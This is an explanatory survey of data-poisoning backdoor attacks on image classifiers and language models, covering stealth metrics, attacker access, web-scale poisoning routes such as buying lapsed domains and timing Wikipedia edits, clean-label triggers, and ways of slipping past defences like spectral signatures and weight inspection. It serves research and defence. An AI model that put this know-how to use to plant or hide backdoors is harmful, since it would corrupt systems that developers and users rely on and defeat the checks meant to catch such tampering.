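# How well backdoors can be hidden in training data when the attacker can see it

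## What a training-data backdoor is and how stealth is measured

A training-data backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns from a few altered examples in its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which may be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a property such as writing style, and then it does what the attacker wants. The backdoor is hard to notice by testing the finished model on ordinary inputs, because they don't contain the trigger. Somebody could in principle inspect the data before training, but whether they would catch the altered examples depends on how ordinary the attacker can make them look to people and to programs.

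### From training to use

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the function on examples, compares each output with the answer in the dataset, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For an image classifier, each example is a picture and the answer is its label. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the answer at each point is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train a large model once on a huge general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. Inference means using the finished model on new inputs, with its weights fixed.

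The training algorithm cannot tell a genuine pattern from a planted one. If every picture with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", a rule linking the square to that label reduces the error, so training adjusts the weights towards that rule.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration in *BadNets*. They began with handwritten digits, copying some training images, brightening a single corner pixel that is otherwise always dark, and giving the copies wrong labels. On normal digits, the resulting network's error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and in some runs it was slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

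Their second case was a detector of US traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detector's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs offset part of that loss in the average. A user who checked accuracy by class might have questioned the drop, but it would not have revealed that the trigger was a yellow square.

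The backdoor also survived further training. After Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a network trained on US signs, using clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. They assumed the attacker was a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training process, and in some of the digit runs they had to adjust the training settings to get the network to learn. An attacker who can only alter data has less control over training.

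### The formal setting

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines the data-only version. The attacker sees a clean training set $S$ and can alter at most a fraction $\alpha$ of it. The attacker splits $S$ into a part to poison, $S_P$, with $|S_P| \le \alpha |S|$, and a part to leave alone, $S_C$. A trigger function $\tau$ takes an example, including its label, and returns an altered version. For instance, it might add a red square to a picture of a horse and change the label to "dog". Applying $\tau$ to everything in $S_P$ gives the poisoned examples $P = \tau(S_P)$, and the victim trains on $S_C \cup P$.

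CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the attacker may alter only 500 of them.

Two conditions decide whether the attack has worked. Write $f(z; S)$ for how well a model trained on $S$ does on an example $z$ (for instance, the probability that it gives $z$'s label), and average this over a set of test examples $S'$:

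$$\mathrm{Perf}(S \to S') = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{z \in S'} f(z; S)$$

Effectiveness requires $\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S'))$ to be large. Since $\tau$ also swaps the label, a high score here means that the model gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. The other condition is that performance on clean inputs stays put:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$$

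Khaddaj and colleagues call this second condition "imperceptibility", but it concerns only the trained model's performance on clean inputs. An attack can meet it with a plainly visible trigger, such as a bright red square on a mislabelled picture of a horse.

A third quantity measures how visible the examples themselves are. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines "perceivable risk" as $R_p = \mathbb{E}[D(x')]$, the average of $D(x')$ over images $x'$ that carry the trigger, where $D(x') = 1$ if a person or a program can detect the image as malicious and 0 if not. An attack's perceivable risk therefore depends on the choice of $D$. A check that looks only for odd pixels gives a different value from one that compares the picture with its label. In the survey's scheme, an attacker trades this risk off against the other two aims, and BadNets gives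 it no weight.

### What clean accuracy leaves out

Three numbers describe most experiments. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered or added, which was 1% in the CIFAR-10 example. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compute it for a classifier by adding the trigger to test images from every class except the target class and counting how many the model assigns to the target. They leave out the target class because a model without a backdoor should also assign those images to the target.

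Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean test images and three models to choose from. The figures are invented.

| Training data | Poison rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| 500 images with a trigger and a false label | 1% | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| 10,000 images with random wrong labels | 20% | 86.5% | 1.7% |

The developer can fill in only the clean accuracy column, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. In that column the first two models differ by ten images out of 10,000, which is well within the noise between two training runs on clean data. Clean accuracy averages over inputs without the trigger and attack success over inputs with it, so a good score on one puts no limit on the other. A clumsy backdoor that lowered clean accuracy would attract attention, but a normal score does not rule out a backdoor.

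Real results are similar to the invented ones. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and got a clean accuracy of 94.7%. With a BadNets patch on 150 of the training images (0.3%), clean accuracy was still 94.7% and the attack success rate was 100%.

The poison rate can be misleading for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and planted a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model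 and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the rate fell more than twentyfold, the attack worked about as well, so the number of poisoned documents is a better guide to whether it will succeed.

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that switches the model from English to German. To check its precision, they measured "near-trigger accuracy", the share of inputs containing a similar but different string for which the model continues in English. Other researchers report the reverse, the false triggered rate, which is how often text that only resembles the trigger activates the backdoor. Both measures matter for stealth because ordinary users will find a backdoor that activates by accident.

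### Backdoors and their neighbours

The third row of the table describes a different attack, poisoning that lowers general accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer compared it with a backdoor on handwritten digits. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. When they instead put a small white patch and a false label on 20% of the images, accuracy stayed at 89.8% and the attack success rate was 98.8%. Ordinary testing would therefore reveal the flipped labels but not the backdoor. It can miss flipped labels too, since a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to them.

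Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has modified, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. They require no change to training, but the attacker has to find a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the weakness in advance and puts it there. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training data and test data, because someone has to put the trigger into an input later.

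Attackers generally have to add a patch or odd phrase to an input themselves, but this is less true of triggers that occur naturally. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored language models, includes some that give hostile responses whenever a particular famous person comes up. Any user who asks about that person activates the backdoor, so the attacker never has to alter an input.

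### Stealth in the data and stealth in use

Papers on backdoors use "stealthy" for two largely unrelated properties. Stealth in the data is how hard it is to find the poisoned examples before or during training. Stealth in use is how hard it is to notice the backdoor in the trained model, its inputs or its outputs.

BadNets has a good deal of the second and almost none of the first. The clean accuracy of the sign detector gives nothing much away, but anyone who opens the right training file sees a stop sign with a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit". This is a dirty-label attack, one whose poisoned examples have wrong labels; clean-label attacks keep the labels right. The main protection for such an example is that nobody opens the file. Someone who looks at 100 random images from a set with a poison rate of 1% has a 63% chance of coming across at least one poisoned image, and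 at 0.3% the chance is 26%. (Coming across it is not the same as recognising it, which is where the appearance of the example starts to matter.)

Hughes and colleagues call a backdoor stealthy if a defender has difficulty detecting the change in the model's behaviour, if the behaviour is hard to elicit in an audit, and if only the intended trigger activates it. These conditions concern how the trained model behaves, which suits their setting, where the defender has the model but no access to the training data. A backdoor could meet all three even if the training examples that created it were very easy to spot. Li and colleagues use criteria that mostly concern the data, calling an attack stealthier if it alters fewer images and changes each one less.

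A single attack can alter the poisoned training images and the triggered images at inference by different amounts. Tajalli and colleagues measured both for one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and found that the alteration was about three times as large in the triggered images. The attack would therefore seem fairly discreet or fairly obvious depending on which figure a report gave.

### Where a defender can look

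There are four points at which a defender might find a backdoor:

- the dataset, with its texts or images and their labels;
- the trained model, meaning its weights and its latent representations, the lists of numbers by which it encodes an input in its inner layers;
- the inputs that arrive at inference, some of which may contain the trigger;
- the outputs, where the misbehaviour itself appears.

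What a defender can inspect depends on their access. A developer who trains a model on someone else's dataset can inspect the dataset, the model, and its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the dataset, and a customer who uses the model through an online service can see only inputs and outputs.

A backdoor can be well hidden at one of these points and easy to detect at another. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer simple factual questions correctly unless the question opened with a certain odd phrase, in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. Testing the outputs would not have revealed the backdoor unless the tester guessed the phrase, since accuracy on questions without it stayed at about 88%.

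Khilar then compared the fine-tuned weights with those of the original model and scored every token by how much fine-tuning had changed the model's handling of it, relative to a handful of clean fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. However, these models had only a few hundred million weights, and the method failed against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. When Khilar trained the models with a penalty on the score, the method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor worked just as well. This attack requires control of the training process, which someone who only supplies data does not have.

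The mismatch between points of inspection seems to be general, at least for images. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks by how much the trigger changes the picture, how far triggered images stand apart in the latent representations, and how concentrated the backdoor is in particular parts of the network. A different attack left the smallest trace on each measure. Attacks that changed the picture less tended, if anything, to leave more of a trace inside the network (a rank correlation of −0.28 between the two kinds of measure). An earlier paper, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), similarly notes that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in the latent representations than BadNets does.

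A faint trace may also mean that the attack failed. Tajalli and colleagues found very little trace inside the network from one of the ten attacks when it was run at a poison rate of 0.3% on a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, and its attack success rate was 3%.

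## What the attacker can see and change in the data

How well an attacker can hide poisoned examples depends partly on what they know about the rest of the training data. An attacker who has read the dataset can imitate it and choose which of its examples to alter, while one who posts text on the web and hopes a crawler will collect it can do neither. Papers on backdoors assume attackers at both extremes and at several points between, so two attacks with the same success rate may require attackers with very different knowledge and access. Papers often state these assumptions in only a sentence or two.

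### Seeing, changing and controlling

An attacker could have any of three powers, which are easy to confuse: seeing the training data, changing some of it by altering or adding examples, and controlling training itself. Controlling training includes choosing the model, its settings and the error that training tries to reduce.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, separates what a poisoning attacker knows from what the attacker can do. It also splits the knowledge into parts, since an attacker may know any combination of the training data, the model and the inputs the model will receive in use.

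People often have only one of the three powers. Anyone can download a public dataset, but that doesn't let them edit the copy other people use. A volunteer who uploads photographs to a shared collection changes it but may not see the rest. The dishonest contractor in BadNets and the attacker in Khilar's adaptive test had all three powers.

The formal setting in the previous section lets the attacker see all of $S$ but make only limited changes to it. If $V$ is the set of examples the attacker sees, then $V = S$ in that setting, and weaker attackers have a smaller $V$. A supplier who knows only their own contribution sees a small part of $S$ and must choose the poisoned part $S_P$ from it, so $S_P \subseteq V$. Someone who posts on the web and knows nothing about the dataset has an empty $V$, and adds examples instead of altering existing ones.

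Cinà and colleagues use two common labels for attackers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target system, including the model. A black-box attacker knows only part of the system or nothing about it, and usually prepares the attack on a stand-in model, hoping it will also work on the target. An attacker who has read the whole dataset but doesn't know which model the victim will train is therefore black-box. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but they show how a defence performs in the worst case.

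### Four levels of sight

| What the attacker sees | A situation in which this happens |
|---|---|
| The whole dataset | A developer fine-tunes a model on a public dataset that accepts contributions |
| Only their own contribution | A botanist supplies the photographs of one species for a plant classifier |
| Only the kind of data | A company trains on private customer-service chats, and similar chats are public |
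| Nothing | Somebody posts comments on websites that a crawler may or may not visit |

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, by He, Xing and colleagues (2024), assumes that the attacker can read the entire clean training set and alter part of it but does not know how the victim will train.

*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the images for one class and sees nothing else. The paper's examples are projects that collect each class from a different source, or that keep contributors' data separate for privacy, as a face-recognition system might. In a slightly easier version, the attacker also has some loosely related images, such as everyday photographs when the victim's dataset consists of traffic signs.

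An attacker who can see an entire public dataset may still not see the data the victim trains on. The developer can filter the dataset, mix it with private data or have a language model rewrite it, and the attacker sees none of these changes.

### What sight is worth

An attacker who has read the dataset can imitate its length, tone, layout and vocabulary, and can judge whether an added phrase would become suspiciously common. The attacker can also choose which examples to alter. Training examples contribute unequally to what a model learns, so a careful choice can do better than a random one. Researchers have measured how much choosing examples helps much more directly than how much imitation helps.

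Nguyen and colleagues tested it for clean-label attacks. The table gives the attack success rate on one standard image network when the attacker put a trigger on 10% of the images in their own class, or 1% of all training images for CIFAR-10 and 0.38% for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each figure for an informed choice is the better of two methods, so these figures slightly overstate how well an informed choice works.

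| Dataset and trigger | Random choice | Informed choice, own images only | Informed choice, with loosely related images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 45.0% | 92.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 37.6% | 60.9% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wave pattern | 60.5% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| GTSRB, small patch | 5.8% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| GTSRB, blended picture | 41.5% | 48.0% | 50.1% |
| GTSRB, wave pattern | 48.1% | 57.1% | 51.7% |

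On CIFAR-10 the gains are large. With half as many altered images, the patch gained even more, rising from 30.8% to 90.0%. On traffic signs every gain in the table is below ten points, and the patch hardly worked whichever images carried it. With a second network on the traffic signs, one of the methods that used related images did worse than random choice for two of the three triggers at every poison rate.

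More data did not reliably help, either. The attacker with only their own images did better in five of the six rows, though they also had a publicly available image model, which contains much general knowledge about photographs. I would not read the four levels of sight as a strict ranking of danger, since what the attacker does with the information seems to matter at least as much as how much they can see.

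Nguyen and colleagues applied the same idea to Narcissus, an attack that tunes its trigger by computer, in a separate test with only 25 altered images. The attack succeeded 56.2% of the time with randomly chosen images, 89.7% with a good choice and 13.1% with a bad one.

These figures measure the strength of an attack, which helps with hiding only indirectly, by letting the attacker alter fewer examples. He and colleagues measured how well the backdoor survives a defence. Their attacker put a BadNets patch and a false label on 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training images (100 pictures). When the pictures were chosen at random, the attack success rate was 99.9% without any defence and 0.5% after spectral signatures, a defence that removes training examples whose latent representations stand out. When the attacker selected the pictures deliberately, the rate was 93.6% without any defence and 20.2%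 after spectral signatures.

The choice therefore lowered the attack's success rate by about six points when no defence was used and raised it by about twenty when one was. Even then, the defence stopped the backdoor on four out of five triggered inputs. He and colleagues also derived this trade-off mathematically for a simplified two-class problem, in which making a poisoned example less of an outlier tends to weaken its effect.

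The benefit varied widely between attacks. Against the same defence, the success rate of a trigger blended into the whole picture rose from 43.7% to 55.7%. An attack already designed to evade this type of defence had little left to gain, rising from 93.1% to 93.7%. The benefit was also smaller when the attacker could change only 1% of the training set. With 50 images poisoned within that 1%, the choice raised the success rate of the BadNets patch under spectral signatures from 0.6% to 8.5%.

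### Attackers who see nothing

An attacker can also succeed without seeing the rest of the training data. In their pre-training experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered poisoned documents at random through the datasets, without tailoring them to the surrounding data. The datasets grew with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The researchers counted any rise above 50 as a successful attack. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean data.

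They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The pre-training documents were not hidden, however. Each contained a long stretch of gibberish, and Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training data, so no reader or filter had a chance to remove them. Their result shows that a model can learn a backdoor from documents that nobody tailored to the corpus, but not that such documents would get past a check. It also leaves open whether the percentage matters more for subtler kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn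 a pre-trained model into an assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did test this. The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the Qwen3 design. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their attacker knew nothing about the model, the rest of the data or the post-training.

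The backdoor made the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string that may appear in a user's own request.

| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
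| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are not attack success rates in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. If a single response to prompt $i$ contains it with probability $p_i$, the expected score over $N$ prompts is

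$$\text{Pass@32} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_i)^{32} \right]$$

A prompt with $p_i = 2\%$ has a 48% chance of counting as a success. A score of 92.7% is compatible with an average of only 7.9% per response, and a score of 10.5% with an average of 0.35%, though the true averages may be higher. The measure is appropriate here because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But it gives higher figures than the measures in most other papers, which allow the model one try per input.

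Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary string, the score was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

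An attacker who cannot see the data still has to guess which style of poisoned document will work. Hu and colleagues tested a second style in the same way, and at the largest size it scored only 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one. The attack also used a large number of poisoned documents, about 500,000. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the score after all post-training was 1.4%. That figure comes from a single training run, and scores varied a lot between runs. The comparison run at the full poison rate scored 20.0%, while the average of three runs at that rate was 10.5%.

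So 250 documents may be plenty for gibberish in a freshly pre-trained model but far too few for a particular command that has to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues tested only fixed commands and models of up to 4 billion weights. Success rose with model size throughout that range, but nobody has shown that the trend continues in today's leading models, which are far larger.

### Whether outsiders' material reaches real datasets

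Both of these experiments start with the poison already in the corpus. An outsider has to get it there first.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could change part of the data in several widely used datasets. Some large image collections are published as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The list stays fixed, but the picture at an address can change, particularly when a domain name lapses and somebody else buys it. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections. With $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets in the study.

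This attacker can see which addresses and captions the dataset contains, so they know that a user who downloads it will collect their picture. But they can't change the captions or add new addresses. Carlini and colleagues found a similar weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Its snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to enter a snapshot before a moderator reversed it.

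The researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that users can tell whether a picture has changed. They also proposed randomising or delaying the snapshots. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the fingerprints, although checking them also rejects pictures that somebody has only resized or saved in another format. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this kind.

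Without a published list, the outsider has to rely on luck. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. They broke the chance of inclusion into three parts:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

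Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers build their training data, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short texts. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted texts. They then ran the results through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset, and 5.5% passed. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of the original pages.

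At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The attacker might still not get a working backdoor, because the two studies used very different texts. The comments averaged 37.5 words, each on a page of other material, while the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens.

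The estimate may also be too high or too low because Graf and colleagues tested one set of filters and posted nothing on live websites, some of which block automated comments. They found that advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, would not work, because such crawlers store pages without the advertisements' text.

Their figures also give a rough idea of how much imitation helps. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with the substituted text, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not regard as significant. Even a perfect imitation of the original comments would therefore have raised the chance of passing by a factor of only about 1.3. These filters score the quality of whole pages and aren't designed to detect poison, so imitation might help more against a check that is.

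### What the attacker doesn't know about training

An attacker who gets into the raw data still has to deal with later steps that an outsider usually knows little about. Developers remove duplicates, select the examples they like best, alter them and then train a model of their own choosing.

Older image attacks were very sensitive to such details. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four published attacks, changing one condition at a time. Two of the attacks were backdoors. The other two had no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one particular picture.

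The four attacks had success rates of 69% to 92% in conditions close to those of the original papers. Data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, made all four less effective. The success rates of the two attacks without triggers fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. One backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used a more common type of network.

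Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a standard test that tightly limited how much the attacker could change each image. When the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the two backdoors succeeded in 1.0% and 2.7% of trials.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the victim's network and still reached success rates above 80% on two networks, although their patch would have exceeded Schwarzschild and colleagues' limit on visible changes. Not knowing the network still reduces the attacker's success. In He and colleagues' experiments, using one type of network to choose the pictures raised the BadNets patch's success against the spectral signatures defense by about 20 points when the victim used the same type, but by only 10 when the victim used another.

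For language models, data selection may be the larger obstacle. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of poisoned fine-tuning typically assume that every poisoned example is used in training. Developers often score examples for quality and keep only the best. When the researchers tested several such selection methods on openly harmful examples, the methods removed many of them, though how many depended on the method and the dataset. In one case the harmful share of the data rose, because the method discarded a larger share of the good examples than of the harmful ones.

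Harmful examples that looked harmless were harder to remove because their quality scores overlapped with those of ordinary data. This work concerns examples that weaken a model's safety training in general, not backdoors, but the point about selection applies to both. If selection removes some of the poison, an attack success rate measured with all of it in place is an upper estimate of what an outsider would achieve.

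Removing duplicates made no difference to whether Graf and colleagues' comments survived, but they used a method that compares whole documents, and one that looks for repeated passages might work better. Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the signal from unnatural strings, including the kind meant to make a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose survived rephrasing.

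Further training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to pre-train a model on clean data, their language-switching trigger slowly became less effective, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. An attacker who doesn't control training can't choose how the poison is mixed in.

The attacker also has to act first. Souly and colleagues note that the defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model, and adapt the inspection to what they find. This advantage is limited for a web-scale corpus, because a filter would have to catch nearly all of a very small amount of poisoned data. Developers who publish their data and filters also lose some of the advantage, because an attacker can test material against the same filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues raise this possibility for open datasets such as Dolma 3, but how much it would help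 an attacker is still unknown.

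## Backdoors hidden from people who look at images and labels

An attacker who knows the dataset well still has to get altered pictures past anyone who looks at them. Papers call such pictures "invisible" in two senses, either because they look unaltered or because their labels match what they show. A picture can have one property without the other. For example, if a picture of a stop sign has a change too faint to see but is labeled "speed limit", a reviewer who checks only the picture will miss the problem, while one who also reads the label will notice it. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat invisible attacks with correct labels as a separate and more serious class.

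| | Label does not fit the picture | Label fits the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture looks altered | Visible patch: a stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit" | Simple clean-label attack: a bird with a patch in the corner, labelled "bird" |
| Picture looks unaltered | Faint or warped change: a normal-looking stop sign, labelled "speed limit". Clean-image attack: an untouched photograph of a horse, labelled "cat" | Refined clean-label attack: a normal-looking bird, labelled "bird" |

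The names are confusing: a clean-image attack, with its untouched pictures and changed labels, is a kind of dirty-label attack.

### Finding the wrong labels

If a poisoned image has a visible patch and a false label, a reviewer could notice either one. The model easily learns to associate the patch with that label because nothing else in the picture explains it.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, measured how easily a defender could find poisoned images with false labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 had a patch and a false label. The score was the loss, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the label in the dataset. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random 300.

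That check misses four-fifths of the poison, but a defender who finds 20 images labeled "bird" that show something else, all with the same pattern in the corner, knows to look for that pattern. A fainter trigger would not help the attacker much, because the high loss comes from the mismatch between picture and label.

### Warped pictures and the people who judged them

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) tried to make the picture itself look natural. Their trigger bends the whole picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched, instead of adding anything to it. People are bad at noticing such small distortions, but neural networks detect them easily. A reviewer would see an ordinary picture with the wrong label.

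On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.6% and clean accuracy was 94.2%, but the attacker controlled training as well as the data. Without a special training procedure, the models learned stray pixel patterns left by the warping software instead of the warp, and a standard detector then caught them. When the warp was very weak, the network treated the altered pictures as ordinary pictures with wrong labels, and the attack became less effective.

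Nguyen and Tran tested five triggers on people. For each trigger they took 25 pictures of traffic signs, made an altered copy of each, and mixed the 50 together. They explained how the attack works to 40 people, who then judged whether each picture was genuine.

| Trigger | Altered pictures judged genuine | Genuine pictures judged altered | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
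| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Wave pattern | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp was much harder to spot than the others, but "imperceptible", the word in the paper's title, is too strong. People caught 61% of the warped pictures, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing. They noticed, for example, that a circular sign was not quite round.

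The test was easier than real inspection in some ways, since half the pictures were altered and the set included the original of each. If 1% of the pictures in a dataset were warped, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag about 18% of the dataset, and only one flagged picture in 29 would be poisoned. But the participants judged only whether each picture was genuine. A reviewer who also read the labels could find the poisoned signs without noticing any warp.

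### Pixel distance and the eye

Most papers measure how far the altered image $x'$ is from the original $x$, usually with a norm $\|x' - x\|_p$, and call the change invisible if the distance is below some limit. They don't test whether people notice it. The choice of norm can reverse which of two triggers counts as smaller. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes two triggers for 1,024-pixel images. A wave pattern changes 951 pixels by at most 6 brightness steps out of 255, while a small patch changes 9 pixels by up to 199 steps. The patch is about 100 times smaller than the wave by the number of altered pixels ($p = 0$), but about 33 times larger by the largest change to any pixel ($p = \infty$).

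A common compromise is the mean squared error, the average squared difference over all $n$ pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2$$

*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) reports this pixel measure as roughly 200 for a wave pattern on each of three datasets, and as 71, 151 and 76 for WaNet's warp. The wave is therefore 1.3 to 2.8 times as large a change, while people in Nguyen and Tran's test made about eleven times as many errors on the warp as on the wave. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have set the triggers at different strengths, but the pixel measure gives little idea of how large the difference is to a person.

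Squared error is a poor measure of what people notice because it compares brightness position by position. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel changes many values a lot, but the picture looks the same. Faint stripes across a clear sky change each value only slightly, but people see them at once.

Pixel distance is easy to compute and repeatable, and it lets a researcher check every altered image, which no panel of volunteers could do. A defender can't compute it, though, because the defender has the altered image $x'$ but not the original $x$. Pixel distance also doesn't measure changes to labels, so in a clean-image attack it is exactly zero for every training image, however wrong the labels are.

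### Why right labels make the attack harder

An attacker can avoid suspicious labels by putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, but this hardly worked when Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. Even when they put the patch on a quarter of the target class (1,250 pictures), the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 patched pictures were enough for a very effective attack.

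The difference follows from how training works. With the loss above, the push that one example gives to the model's score $s_y$ for its label is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y} = 1 - p_y$$

If the model already recognises a bird and gives the label "bird" a probability $p_y$ of 0.98, the push is only 0.02, and training barely strengthens the link between the patch in the corner and the label. If the picture shows a truck but the label is still "bird", $p_y$ may be 0.01 and the push 0.99, about fifty times as strong. The truck's own features suggest a different label, so only the patch helps the model predict "bird".

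Turner and colleagues altered the pictures to make them hard for a network to recognise but not for a person. With 75 such pictures, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half the classes. Stronger alterations worked better but made the labels less believable. The researchers chose a level at which every picture they inspected still matched its label, though they judged this themselves rather than testing it on outsiders.

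Two other results from Turner and colleagues support this explanation. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures, the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so it had been relying on the trigger and not on the bird. When they poisoned the whole target class, the model got that entire class wrong whenever the trigger was absent. The Narcissus experiment in the previous section also fits, because the pictures in Nguyen and colleagues' "good" choice were hard to classify and those in their "bad" choice were easy.

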